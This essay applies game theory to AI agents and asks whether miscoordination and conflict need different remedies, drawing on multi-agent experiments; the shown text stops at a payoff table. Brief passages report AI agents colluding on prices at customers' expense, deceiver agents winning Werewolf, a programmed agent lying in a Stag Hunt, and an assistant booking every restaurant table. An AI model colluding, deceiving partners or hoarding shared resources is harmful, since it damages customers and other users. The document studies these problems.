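# Matching Remedies to Coordination Failures and Conflicts Between AI Agents

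## Two kinds of failure and the claim that each needs its own remedy

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with tools attached, that pursues a task over many steps by acting and reacting to the results. When several agents share a codebase, market or street, what each one achieves depends partly on what the others do. The group can get a bad result even if every agent does its own job well. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems sort such failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it because their actions do not fit together. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but partly overlap reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome.

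A common claim is that miscoordination calls for communication, conventions and shared technical standards, while conflict calls for binding commitments, redesigned incentives or outside enforcement. The choice matters in practice because building a message format is very different from building a system of penalties. Three documents on AI agents, from 2020, 2025 and 2026, pair failures with remedies in roughly this way, though none states this as a strict rule.

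In a compiler project at Anthropic, agents with a shared goal got in each other's way. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how he had 16 instances of the model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if a second agent claimed the same task, the version-control system made it pick another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to work on. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by dividing the work, without changing the agents' goal. He had GCC, an existing compiler, build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler build the rest, so that different agents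 fixed bugs in different files.

Dividing the work would not help two agents haggling over a price. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of language models that trade with incomplete information, includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller. The good cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer, so any price in between would have left both better off. The seller asked for 45 and then 34. The buyer offered 25 and then 26, and the seller walked away. At 26, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but both got nothing. AI agents have also bargained outside the laboratory. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents representing both sides.

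### Payoffs, equilibria and dominant actions

Game theory describes these situations with small tables. Suppose two cars meet on a road with no rule about which side to drive on.

| | Column keeps left | Column keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each number is a payoff, which measures how good the outcome is for one agent by that agent's own goals. The first number in a cell belongs to the agent that picks the row and the second to the agent that picks the column. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two equally good equilibria, one where both cars choose left and one where both choose right. The only problem is that neither car knows what the other will do.

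The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different sort of problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives it these payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The same holds for Column, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent 0.

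Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Every cell in this table lies on the frontier except mutual defection, where two self-interested agents end up. Knowing what the other would do was all the two cars needed, but it doesn't help here because Row's best action is the same either way.

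### Where Hammond and colleagues draw the line

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) builds a taxonomy on this difference. It counts a failure as miscoordination only if the agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents on a team that wins or loses together meet this standard, but two agents that want a prize only one can win do not, although their goals look alike. People rarely meet it (teammates care who scores), but a developer can give any number of software agents exactly the same goal. Miscoordination in this strict sense is therefore most likely when several agents work on one job for a single principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. The paper then loosens the requirement to "approximately" the same objectives. Two self-driving cars with different owners count, since a collision would harm each far more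 than pushing ahead could benefit it.

Their definition of conflict is much broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests partly overlap and partly diverge. Wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake and the failed sale at 26 all qualify. Even a completed deal qualifies if it leaves unclaimed gains that both sides could have shared. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models as negotiators on 160 tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but had trouble reaching the frontier.

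The definition also depends only on the setting and the outcome, not the cause. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced the taxonomy, shortens conflict to "failure to cooperate due to differing goals", which does specify a cause. The seller that refused 26 was in a mixed-motive setting and ended off the frontier, so the case counts as conflict. Yet the refusal left the seller 3.6 worse off by its own reckoning, which looks at least as much like poor bargaining as like a clash of interests. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures from incompetence separately, among risk factors that cut across the taxonomy, but an engineer choosing a remedy cannot tell from the label "conflict" alone whether the problem was poor bargaining or clashing interests.

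Neither category covers agents with completely opposed interests, because no outcome can help one such agent without hurting another. The taxonomy's third category is collusion, which is cooperation between agents that people do not want, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. The risk of collusion limits every remedy for the other failures, since whatever helps agents work together may also help them work together against someone else.

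Hammond and colleagues list the following remedies for miscoordination and conflict.

| Failure | Remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Communication | Agents announce what they will do, with agreed protocols where safety depends on it |
| | Norms and conventions | Common rules of behaviour, which designers choose or which emerge over time |
| | Modelling other agents | Predicting what others will do when there is little chance to talk |
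| Conflict | Learning peer and pool incentivisation | Agents, or a designer above them, learn to reward and penalise behaviour so that cooperation pays |
| | Establishing trust | Credible commitments, and ways for agents to inspect one another |
| | Normative approaches to equilibrium selection | Principles for settling on one of several defensible outcomes, such as rules for a fair bargain |
| | Cooperative dispositions | Training agents to weigh future rewards more, to dislike unequal results or to be less vengeful |
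| | Agent governance | Laws, institutions and human oversight that apply to agents |
| | Evidential reasoning | An agent that faces a near-copy of itself expects the copy to choose as it does, and cooperates for that reason |

The miscoordination rows are based on a short argument. If agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one of them can announce its intended action and the rest can follow. Because their preferences are identical, the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The argument no longer applies when preferences differ.

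That supports half of the claim well, but the list gives weaker support for the other half, that conflict needs a different remedy. Equilibrium selection is listed under conflict, although it addresses a surplus of workable but incompatible solutions, which is also the two cars' problem. Norms are listed by name under miscoordination and appear again under conflict as a way to encourage or sanction behaviour. Hammond and colleagues present all nine entries as research directions and acknowledge how unfinished the conflict entries are. As of early 2025, the incentive methods had worked only for fairly simple learning agents and had not really transferred to language models. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a remedy that rewrites every agent's objectives will probably fail where private, self-interested developers build the agents independently.

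### Four games, four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues start from four capabilities that help agents cooperate (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and illustrate each with a two-player game.

Understanding goes with a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D.

| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
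| **Row: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

C is dominant for Column, while Row does well on either problem as long as Column works on it too. The only equilibrium is for both to choose C, which is also the best outcome for both. But if Row does not know Column's payoffs, it may choose D by mistake. With these payoffs, C is the better choice for Row only if Row thinks the chance of Column choosing C is above about 52 per cent. Once Row learns Column's preferences, it can infer that Column will choose C and do the same, without any message from Column.

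In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. Knowing the payoffs is not enough for them to coordinate.

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row: hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hare together. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2, while hunting hare is safe. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to do either, stag is worth −0.1 on average and hare is worth 0, so a cautious Row chooses hare, which leads to the worse equilibrium. Dafoe and colleagues propose communication as the remedy. If Row announces "stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is stag. Stag is then Row's best action too, so Row has an incentive to do what it announced.

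Chicken has two drivers heading straight at each other.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

There are again two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but they disagree about who should swerve. Talk is much less useful here because if Row declares that it will go straight, Column gains by pretending not to hear or believe it. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks at random with even odds, and they crash a quarter of the time. A credible commitment can settle who swerves. If Row visibly cannot swerve, Column's best reply is to swerve, which gives it 0.5 instead of 0. They avoid the crash, and Row gets the larger payoff.

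In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate fails because the other agent still gains more by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues propose a conditional commitment, in which Row binds itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Their alternative is an institution, a set of rules that changes the game or ties it to other games. For example, the rules could make the agents play repeatedly. Against a partner that stops cooperating for good after one defection, an agent that defects gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while steady cooperation brings 1 every round. With the payoffs above, cooperation is the better choice as long as the agent values each next round at least a third as much as the present one. Talk alone would not produce cooperation, because defection would remain the dominant action.

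On a strict reading of Hammond and colleagues' definitions, none of these four games is a game of identical preferences. When one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, the first loses 1.2 and the second loses nothing, so the two rank that outcome differently. Two agents stuck on hares would then be in conflict, even though they could solve the problem with a message. In the assurance game and the Stag Hunt, the outcome that both agents like best is an equilibrium, and they only need to find it. In Chicken, they disagree over which equilibrium to have, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the good outcome is not an equilibrium. These differences are a better guide to the remedy than whether the agents "share a goal", particularly because most real problems have a common part and a contested part.

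Dafoe and colleagues present the games only as illustrations, and they say that commitment "may help" where communication fails. Their notion of an institution includes conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and Hammond and colleagues count conventions as a cure for miscoordination. Dafoe and colleagues also expect good institutions to improve understanding, communication and commitment all at once. In their account, the capabilities build on one another, and an agent needs more of them in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Stag Hunt.

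### A framework for organisations that deploy agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, offers the most practical version of the pairing. It addresses organisations that use agents and distinguishes between agents governed by a single organisation, by several organisations under agreed rules, and by nobody in particular, as on the open internet. Miscoordination is a risk even when one organisation runs everything, but what Reid and colleagues call strategic and incentive failures arise only when agents from different organisations interact. This fits Hammond and colleagues' view that agents are most likely to have identical goals when they share a single principal.

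The main control for miscoordination is the structured handoff, in which agents pass information through a fixed form instead of free text. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks an office chatbot for a trip to Sydney. In free text, the chatbot passes on a fair summary that omits the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form would block the booking until someone filled in the departure airport. For handoffs between organisations, the framework adds an agreed vocabulary, because a field such as "deadline" can mean different things to each.

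Strategic failures need different controls. To address deceptive bargaining, the framework offers human approval for large transactions, records of past conduct, and commitment devices such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. To address the overuse of a shared resource, it offers quotas, prices and rationing, which the shared framework has to enforce. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not work because an organisation that holds its own agents back loses out to those that do not.

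Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe specific controls and note that one control can address several failures, although their approach may look like a practical version of the common claim that each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Their lists include structured handoffs again as a control on collusion, because agents that can only fill in fields have fewer ways to conspire. They also list dispute resolution both for misread messages between organisations and for bargaining in bad faith.

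Matching remedies to failures is hard on the open internet for a more basic reason, which is that an agent there cannot tell a well-meaning partner's mistake from an attack. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing the deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although competent human players find the game roughly balanced. They advise treating every unknown counterparty as untrusted, which means choosing a protection without first knowing whether a failure is a mistake or an attack.

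### What more capable agents would change

Hammond and colleagues expect improvements in AI to affect the two failures differently. Better communication and better reasoning about other agents should reduce miscoordination, leaving mainly the cases where agents have no time to communicate, or where complexity or privacy hinders them. Conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own side's interest.

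This forecast is based on incentives, not measurements. The compiler project suggests that its hopeful half is only partly right. Claude's agents often made conflicting edits to the same code, and Carlini reports that they could merge these without help. But they stayed stuck on the kernel until a person reorganised the work.

Hammond and colleagues argue that AI could either reduce conflict or worsen it. AI systems could search a wider range of settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each party a reason to use AI to gain an advantage. Their example is a personal assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Better communication skills would speed up the bookings without removing the user's incentive to make them.

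## What communication changes and what it leaves alone

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds no one and sending it does not directly change anyone's payoffs. Most of what AI agents send one another fits that description, including status updates, statements of intent and opening offers. Such a message can still affect the outcome, because the receiving agent may change its view of what the sender knows or will do, and act on that view. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk often helps but guarantees nothing. They disagree both with economists who dismissed talk because it gives nobody a reason to be honest and with those who assumed that players who can talk will find the best equilibrium. Since cheap talk changes only beliefs, it helps only if some change in belief would make a different action best.

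### How much a belief can do

In the Stag Hunt of Dafoe and colleagues, a hunter gets 1 for a shared stag, −1.2 for hunting stag alone and 0 for hunting hare. If p is the hunter's estimate of the chance that the partner will hunt stag, hunting stag is worth p − 1.2(1 − p) on average. This is above 0, and so better than hare, when p is more than about 55 per cent. A hunter who puts p at 50 per cent is less than five percentage points short, so the partner's announcement only has to raise p slightly to make stag the better choice.

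In their one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the same calculation always favours defection. If p is now the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 1.5p − 0.5 and defecting is worth 1.5p, so defecting is worth 0.5 more whatever the value of p.

| Estimated chance that the partner cooperates or hunts stag | Gain from hunting stag instead of hare | Gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
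|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 55% | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | −0.5 |

Even a promise that the other agent fully believes leaves the last column unchanged.

Games with several equilibria that the agents rank differently fall between these cases. Suppose agents from two firms must settle on one file format. Each gets 2 if both use its own firm's format, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if they differ. If only one agent speaks, that settles the matter, because the listener does best by following. If both speak, each will probably name its own format, and they will still have no agreement. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction. More talk can end the deadlock, since either agent can always give in and say "you choose". Rabin showed in 1994 that with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at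 least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. But the haggling can use up much of the gain from agreeing, so a fixed rule about who decides may serve them better.

### When an announcement is believable

So far the listener has believed the speaker. Farrell and Rabin give two tests of whether it should. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the second restaurant", from someone who wants company at dinner, passes both tests. "I will cooperate", in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, fails both. The speaker gains by defecting whatever the listener believes, and wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the message is true.

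The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that this is not enough, and used the following version of the game to show why.

| | Column: stag | Column: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Row has decided to hunt rabbits. It gets 7 if Column hunts rabbits too, but 8 if Column hunts stag and leaves all the rabbits to Row. Row therefore wants Column to hunt stag, and gains by saying "stag" whether it means it or not, so a careful Column should learn nothing from the announcement. Hunting stag is also risky for Column, because it is the better choice only if the chance of Row hunting stag is above 7/8.

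The objection doesn't apply to every Stag Hunt. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does, so an agent that plans to hunt hare has nothing to gain by lying about it. The two games have the same equilibria, and most people would call both a Stag Hunt. Someone who designs a protocol for agents therefore also needs to check how much an agent that breaks its word gains from being trusted.

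Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work in his game anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In each pair, one player marked A or B on a slip that read "I intend to play", and the other saw it before choosing. Charness used three sets of Stag Hunt payoffs, one of them Aumann's multiplied by ten, and a Prisoner's Dilemma as a control.

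| Game | Order of events | Senders who signalled the cooperative action | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | No message | – | 16% |
| Stag Hunt | Message, then action | 95% | 86% |
| Stag Hunt | Action, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Message, then action | 79% | 2% |

In the second row, people did not behave as Aumann's argument predicts. Senders could have profited by lying, but nearly all who signalled "stag" went on to hunt it, and receivers were right to trust them. The results in the last row match the theory. Most senders promised to cooperate, but only 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative, and receivers ignored the promises.

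The third row is harder to explain. Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism was compelling if a player settles on a move before writing the message, but much less clear if the message comes first. In theory the order changes neither the payoffs nor the temptation to mislead. But when Charness made senders commit to an action before they wrote, the results differed between groups. Of the six groups, two hunted stag almost all the time, two quickly gave up on it, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. This may matter for AI agents, because a model that reasons privately before it writes can settle on its move first, and an observer who sees only the message and the action cannot tell whether it did.

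Communication helped less in other experiments on Aumann's game. Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), let both players send messages. Players signalled the efficient action 81 per cent of the time but took it only 42 per cent, up from 19 per cent without messages. Charness then used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, and 84 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, so the payoffs alone don't explain the weaker result. The form of the messages or the pool of participants might, but Charness draws no firm conclusion.

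However, two-way messages sometimes work better than one-way messages. In an earlier Stag Hunt by Cooper and colleagues, whose figures Charness also gives, pairs reached the efficient outcome 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent with a message from one player and 90 per cent with messages from both. In that game, as in the game of Dafoe and colleagues, a player who intended to play safe gained nothing from the other's trust. When Charness repeated the Cooper game, 20 of the 23 senders who played safe had said that they would. Talk therefore worked best in a game where both players wanted the same equilibrium and neither had a reason to lie.

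### Talk about facts when interests differ

Agents also tell one another things that only the sender knows, such as how urgent a job is or what a product costs to make. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of this information gets through when the sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly untrue.

Suppose that a team's agent asks a scheduling agent for time on a shared computer. The job needs a share t of the machine. Only the team's agent knows t, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The scheduler picks a share y and wants it to equal t, so its payoff is −(y − t)². The team's agent wants slightly more than the job needs, so its payoff is −(y − t − b)², where the bias b measures how far apart the two agents' interests are. Both agents know b. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on this model, the informed party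 is an adviser who always favours somewhat more intervention than the president does.

Honest reporting of exact numbers is not an equilibrium. If the scheduler took the stated number at face value, the team's agent would report t + b, the amount it wants, instead of t, the amount it is due. If the scheduler subtracted b to correct for this, the agent would add b again. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the agent reports only rough categories. An agent that wants slightly more than its due may prefer to report "small" honestly, because reporting "large" would get it far more than it wants.

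With two categories, "small" covers jobs below a boundary x and "large" covers jobs above it. The scheduler allocates x/2, the middle of the lower range, when the report is "small", and (1 + x)/2, the middle of the upper range, when it is "large". An agent whose job is on the boundary must be indifferent between the two allocations, so its ideal share, x + b, has to lie halfway between them. That gives x = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias b of 1/20, the boundary is at 0.4. With a bias of 1/4, it is at 0, so the "small" category is empty.

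With more categories, each one is wider than the one below it by 4b, for the same reason. For N categories, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and the categories fit only if that total is less than 1. A bias of 1/20 allows at most three categories, since the total is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. With three, the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the scheduler allocates about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Even a bias of 1/100 allows only seven different messages. At a bias of 1/4 or more, no message carries any information, although both agents still agree that bigger jobs should get more time.

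This result counts against a strict rule that talk is only for agents with the same goal. At a bias of 1/20 the two agents have different goals, yet the three messages cut the scheduler's average squared error by about four-fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016, and the team's agent gains by the same amount. As the agents' interests move apart, talk becomes less precise in steps before it becomes useless. Talk never reduces the bias b. To get reports finer than three categories, the scheduler has to change the team's incentives or find a way to check the claims.

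The formula gives the most that talk can achieve, and agents may achieve less. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the general theorem that an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of categories, down to a single one, which economists call babbling. In babbling, the sender's words have no connection to the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither can gain by changing only their own behavior. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. AI agents from different developers can't always count on the shared meanings this requires. The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, but an agent dealing with a stranger on the open internet usually doesn't.

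### Why people cooperate more after talking

Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), a meta-analysis of human experiments, found that talking raises cooperation in social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation does not predict this effect, which appears even in games that people play only once. The effect is larger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages, which may partly explain why a mark on a slip of paper achieved so little in Charness's control.

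One explanation is that the payoffs in the table were not the ones the participants cared about. Farrell and Rabin suggest that, for moderate stakes, people treat the dilemma as a coordination game, because they want to cooperate as long as the other person does. Suppose that a player feels bad about cheating a partner who cooperated, and that this feeling lowers the player's payoff by 0.6. In the game of Dafoe and colleagues, defecting against a cooperator then gives a payoff of 0.9 instead of 1.5, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, and cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 83 per cent likely to cooperate. The dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, in which talk can help the players coordinate on cooperation.

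Another explanation is that the talk itself creates the feeling. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) asks whether discussion helps in one-shot dilemmas because it makes people feel like members of a group or because it activates social norms, and argues for norms. If someone minds breaking a promise but would not have minded defecting without making one, the promise has changed that person's payoffs, so it was never cheap talk in the strict sense. On this account the human evidence doesn't refute the theory, but a designer can't predict from the prizes alone whether talk will work. The designer also needs to know whether the agents care about keeping their word.

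### Small language models in four games

For AI agents, that depends on training, and experiments can test it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reports on 19,200 pairings of small language models, using versions of Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair played ten rounds of one game without being told when it would end. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (which has the same structure as Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperation is the dominant action. In half of the pairings, both agents sent one short, non-binding sentence before each round.

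The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent of opportunities and made mutual cooperation more common in every game.

| Game | Both cooperated, without messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% |

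Talk produced a gain of 30 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a gain nearly as large in Harmony, where agents that follow their own interest already cooperate and there is no strategic problem for talk to solve. The gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not strong evidence against using talk only for miscoordination. Much of what the messages fixed was erratic play that no incentive in these games explains. Without messages, 92 per cent of the Qwen agents and 83 per cent of the Granite agents switched their action at every opportunity, usually in step with their partner, so that the pair alternated between cooperating and defecting together.

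Falcon and Gemma were steadier, and they give a better idea of the effect of messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised their cooperation rates by about 10 percentage points, from a little over 70 per cent to about 80. In Harmony, where both already cooperated more than 85 per cent of the time, the rates rose by less than 1 point. Messages therefore seem to have an effect specific to the dilemma, but it is much smaller than the table suggests.

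The content of the messages also mattered less than one might expect. Lorè and colleagues replayed rounds with different text in the prompt and calculated how likely each model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's actual message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, while four unrelated sentences on subjects such as the colour of the sky lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the irrelevant text had about the same effect as the real message. The instructions told agents not to disclose their chosen action in their messages, so the result is harder to explain as agents announcing plans and believing one another.

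The agents in this experiment also played the dilemma repeatedly. Talk is powerless in the one-shot version, but repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here (5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), it does so if each agent values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Always defecting is an equilibrium too, so the agents have a good equilibrium and a bad one, much as in a Stag Hunt, and a message can help them find the good one. Farrell and Rabin describe the same possibility for two rival firms, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." That offer is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to accept. They doubt that this makes the offer harmless, and antitrust law reflects a similar doubt.

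In 2024, Piatti and colleagues compared agents that could talk to each other with agents that could not, using GovSim, a simulation in which language models repeatedly draw on a shared resource such as a fishery. The agents that could talk overused the resource less. This game was also repeated, so the agents could agree on limits in conversation and then see whether the others kept to them.

Lorè and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for stronger models, and there are reasons to expect a different pattern. A more capable model should cooperate in Harmony without help, so the part of the gain that came from steadier play would mostly disappear. In repeated dilemmas, talk could still help such models settle on the better equilibrium, perhaps more reliably, because they can say exactly how they will respond to a defection. One-shot dilemmas look less promising. Tewolde,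 Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in them when no mechanism supports cooperation. A friendly message doesn't change the payoffs, so a model that defects because it has compared them will still defect. Talk would help there only if training had also made the model somewhat reluctant to break its word.

### When one agent lies

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, June 2026) tested larger models in a game where talk should work well. Four agents, each running on a different model, played five rounds of a Stag Hunt. An agent that hunted hare got 3, while one that hunted stag got 10 if all four did so and 0 otherwise. Before each round, every agent broadcast a single word. An agent that thinks the other three decide independently should hunt stag only if it puts the chance of each one doing so at 67 per cent or more, so it needs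 considerable reassurance. With honest messages, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds.

El Mir and colleagues then programmed one agent to say "stag" every time but hunt hare. Group cooperation fell to zero, because catching the stag takes all four agents. Among the other three, the share hunting stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second. Their written reasoning shows that they had noticed the lie, but some kept hunting stag even though it earned them nothing. Qwen and Llama mostly persisted and earned 0.45 a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hare for good and earned 2.42. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced two of the models, both newcomers also switched, although GPT-4o was less consistent in larger groups.

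Aumann had in mind a liar who gains from being believed. The lying agent in this experiment gained nothing from the others' trust, since choosing hare yields 3 whatever they do, and it gave up the chance of 10. A self-interested agent would have no reason to behave like this. The experiment therefore shows what a faulty or hostile agent can do to a group that relies on talk, but it provides little evidence about the ordinary incentive to mislead.

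In another test in the same study, this time without a liar, El Mir and colleagues arranged the agents in a ring, so that each saw the messages of only two of the other three. When the prompt told the agents about this restriction, all four hunted stag in 5 per cent of rounds. When the restriction applied but the prompt didn't mention it, they did so in 100 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the second prompt also left out the number of players. But the payoffs were the same and each agent saw the same share of the messages, so the difference came from what the agents believed about the others.

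Hiding the restriction is hardly a remedy, since it works by keeping the agents from having a doubt that may be justified. More messages would not have helped the groups with a liar either, because the three honest agents already knew they couldn't trust what the fourth said. They would have needed to replace that agent, penalise it or hunt without it to catch a stag, and the rules of the game allowed none of these.

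## Conventions and interoperability standards

Agents that repeatedly face the same problem don't need to communicate each time if they already share a rule for it. A convention is a shared pattern of behaviour that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do. An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets agents built by different parties find, understand and call one another. Both work mainly by changing what agents expect of each other, as cheap talk does, but unlike a single message they have to keep working across many interactions, often with nobody watching.

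### Why a convention can enforce itself

*Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, describes how the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off every local call after three minutes. If both people then rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, neither got a call. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back. No one had to enforce this, because anyone who expected the other person to follow the habit did best by following it too.

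Lewis required a convention to be more than a Nash equilibrium. It had to be what he called a coordination equilibrium, in which no agent would be better off if any one agent, itself or another, had acted differently. When two drivers both keep left, each would be worse off if either moved to the right, so each wants the other to keep left too. Chicken doesn't meet this condition, because when Row swerves and Column goes straight, neither gains by changing its own move, but Row would get 1 instead of 0.5 if Column swerved too.

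When Lewis's condition holds, an agent gains nothing by secretly breaking the rule and has good reason to show that it is complying. But each agent must also expect the others to conform, and this expectation can fail even when their interests coincide.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes form such expectations without talking. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize only if they matched a partner, and 36 of 42 said heads. Heads stands out as the usual first answer, even though the payoffs don't favour it. Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point. Two copies of one AI model may well share focal points, but separately trained models may not.

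### Two models and two rules for emergency vehicles

Hammond and colleagues tested whether simulated drivers trained on conflicting conventions could coordinate. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training each further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In each run, a vision model described the road scene to both drivers, and each chose what to do. The fine-tuned pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

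Both drivers had the same task, and each followed a rule that works well among drivers trained like itself. Training made each driver better at following its home convention, but the pair did much worse together. The untuned models probably did better because they shared defaults and reacted to the same description in the same way.

A shared rule, whether left or right, should remove most of the gap between 31 failures and 2. It would not remove the two failures of the untuned models, which had no conflicting training and must have failed for some other reason, such as misreading the scene. It also would not stop a driver from following the ambulance to get through traffic faster, because that driver knows the rule and benefits from breaking it.

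A car should pull left in Delhi and right in Chicago, so a way to tell which rule applies locally is a better remedy than a single worldwide rule. A current model could probably work out the local rule from road signs. Agents from two companies may have no such clue if each follows an unwritten in-house habit, such as which side retries a failed request. Hammond and colleagues make the similar point that agents can't always declare a convention before they first interact.

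The researchers trained the agents to follow conflicting rules, so the experiment measures how much damage such rules can do but provides little evidence of how often agents will have them.

### When each side prefers its own standard

Unlike the simulated drivers, for whom either side was equally good, companies usually care which standard wins, because each has built products around its own by the time they try to agree. Suppose two companies' agents can work together only if both use the same standard, as with the two firms' file formats.

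| | Column uses Row's standard | Column uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses its own standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row uses Column's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

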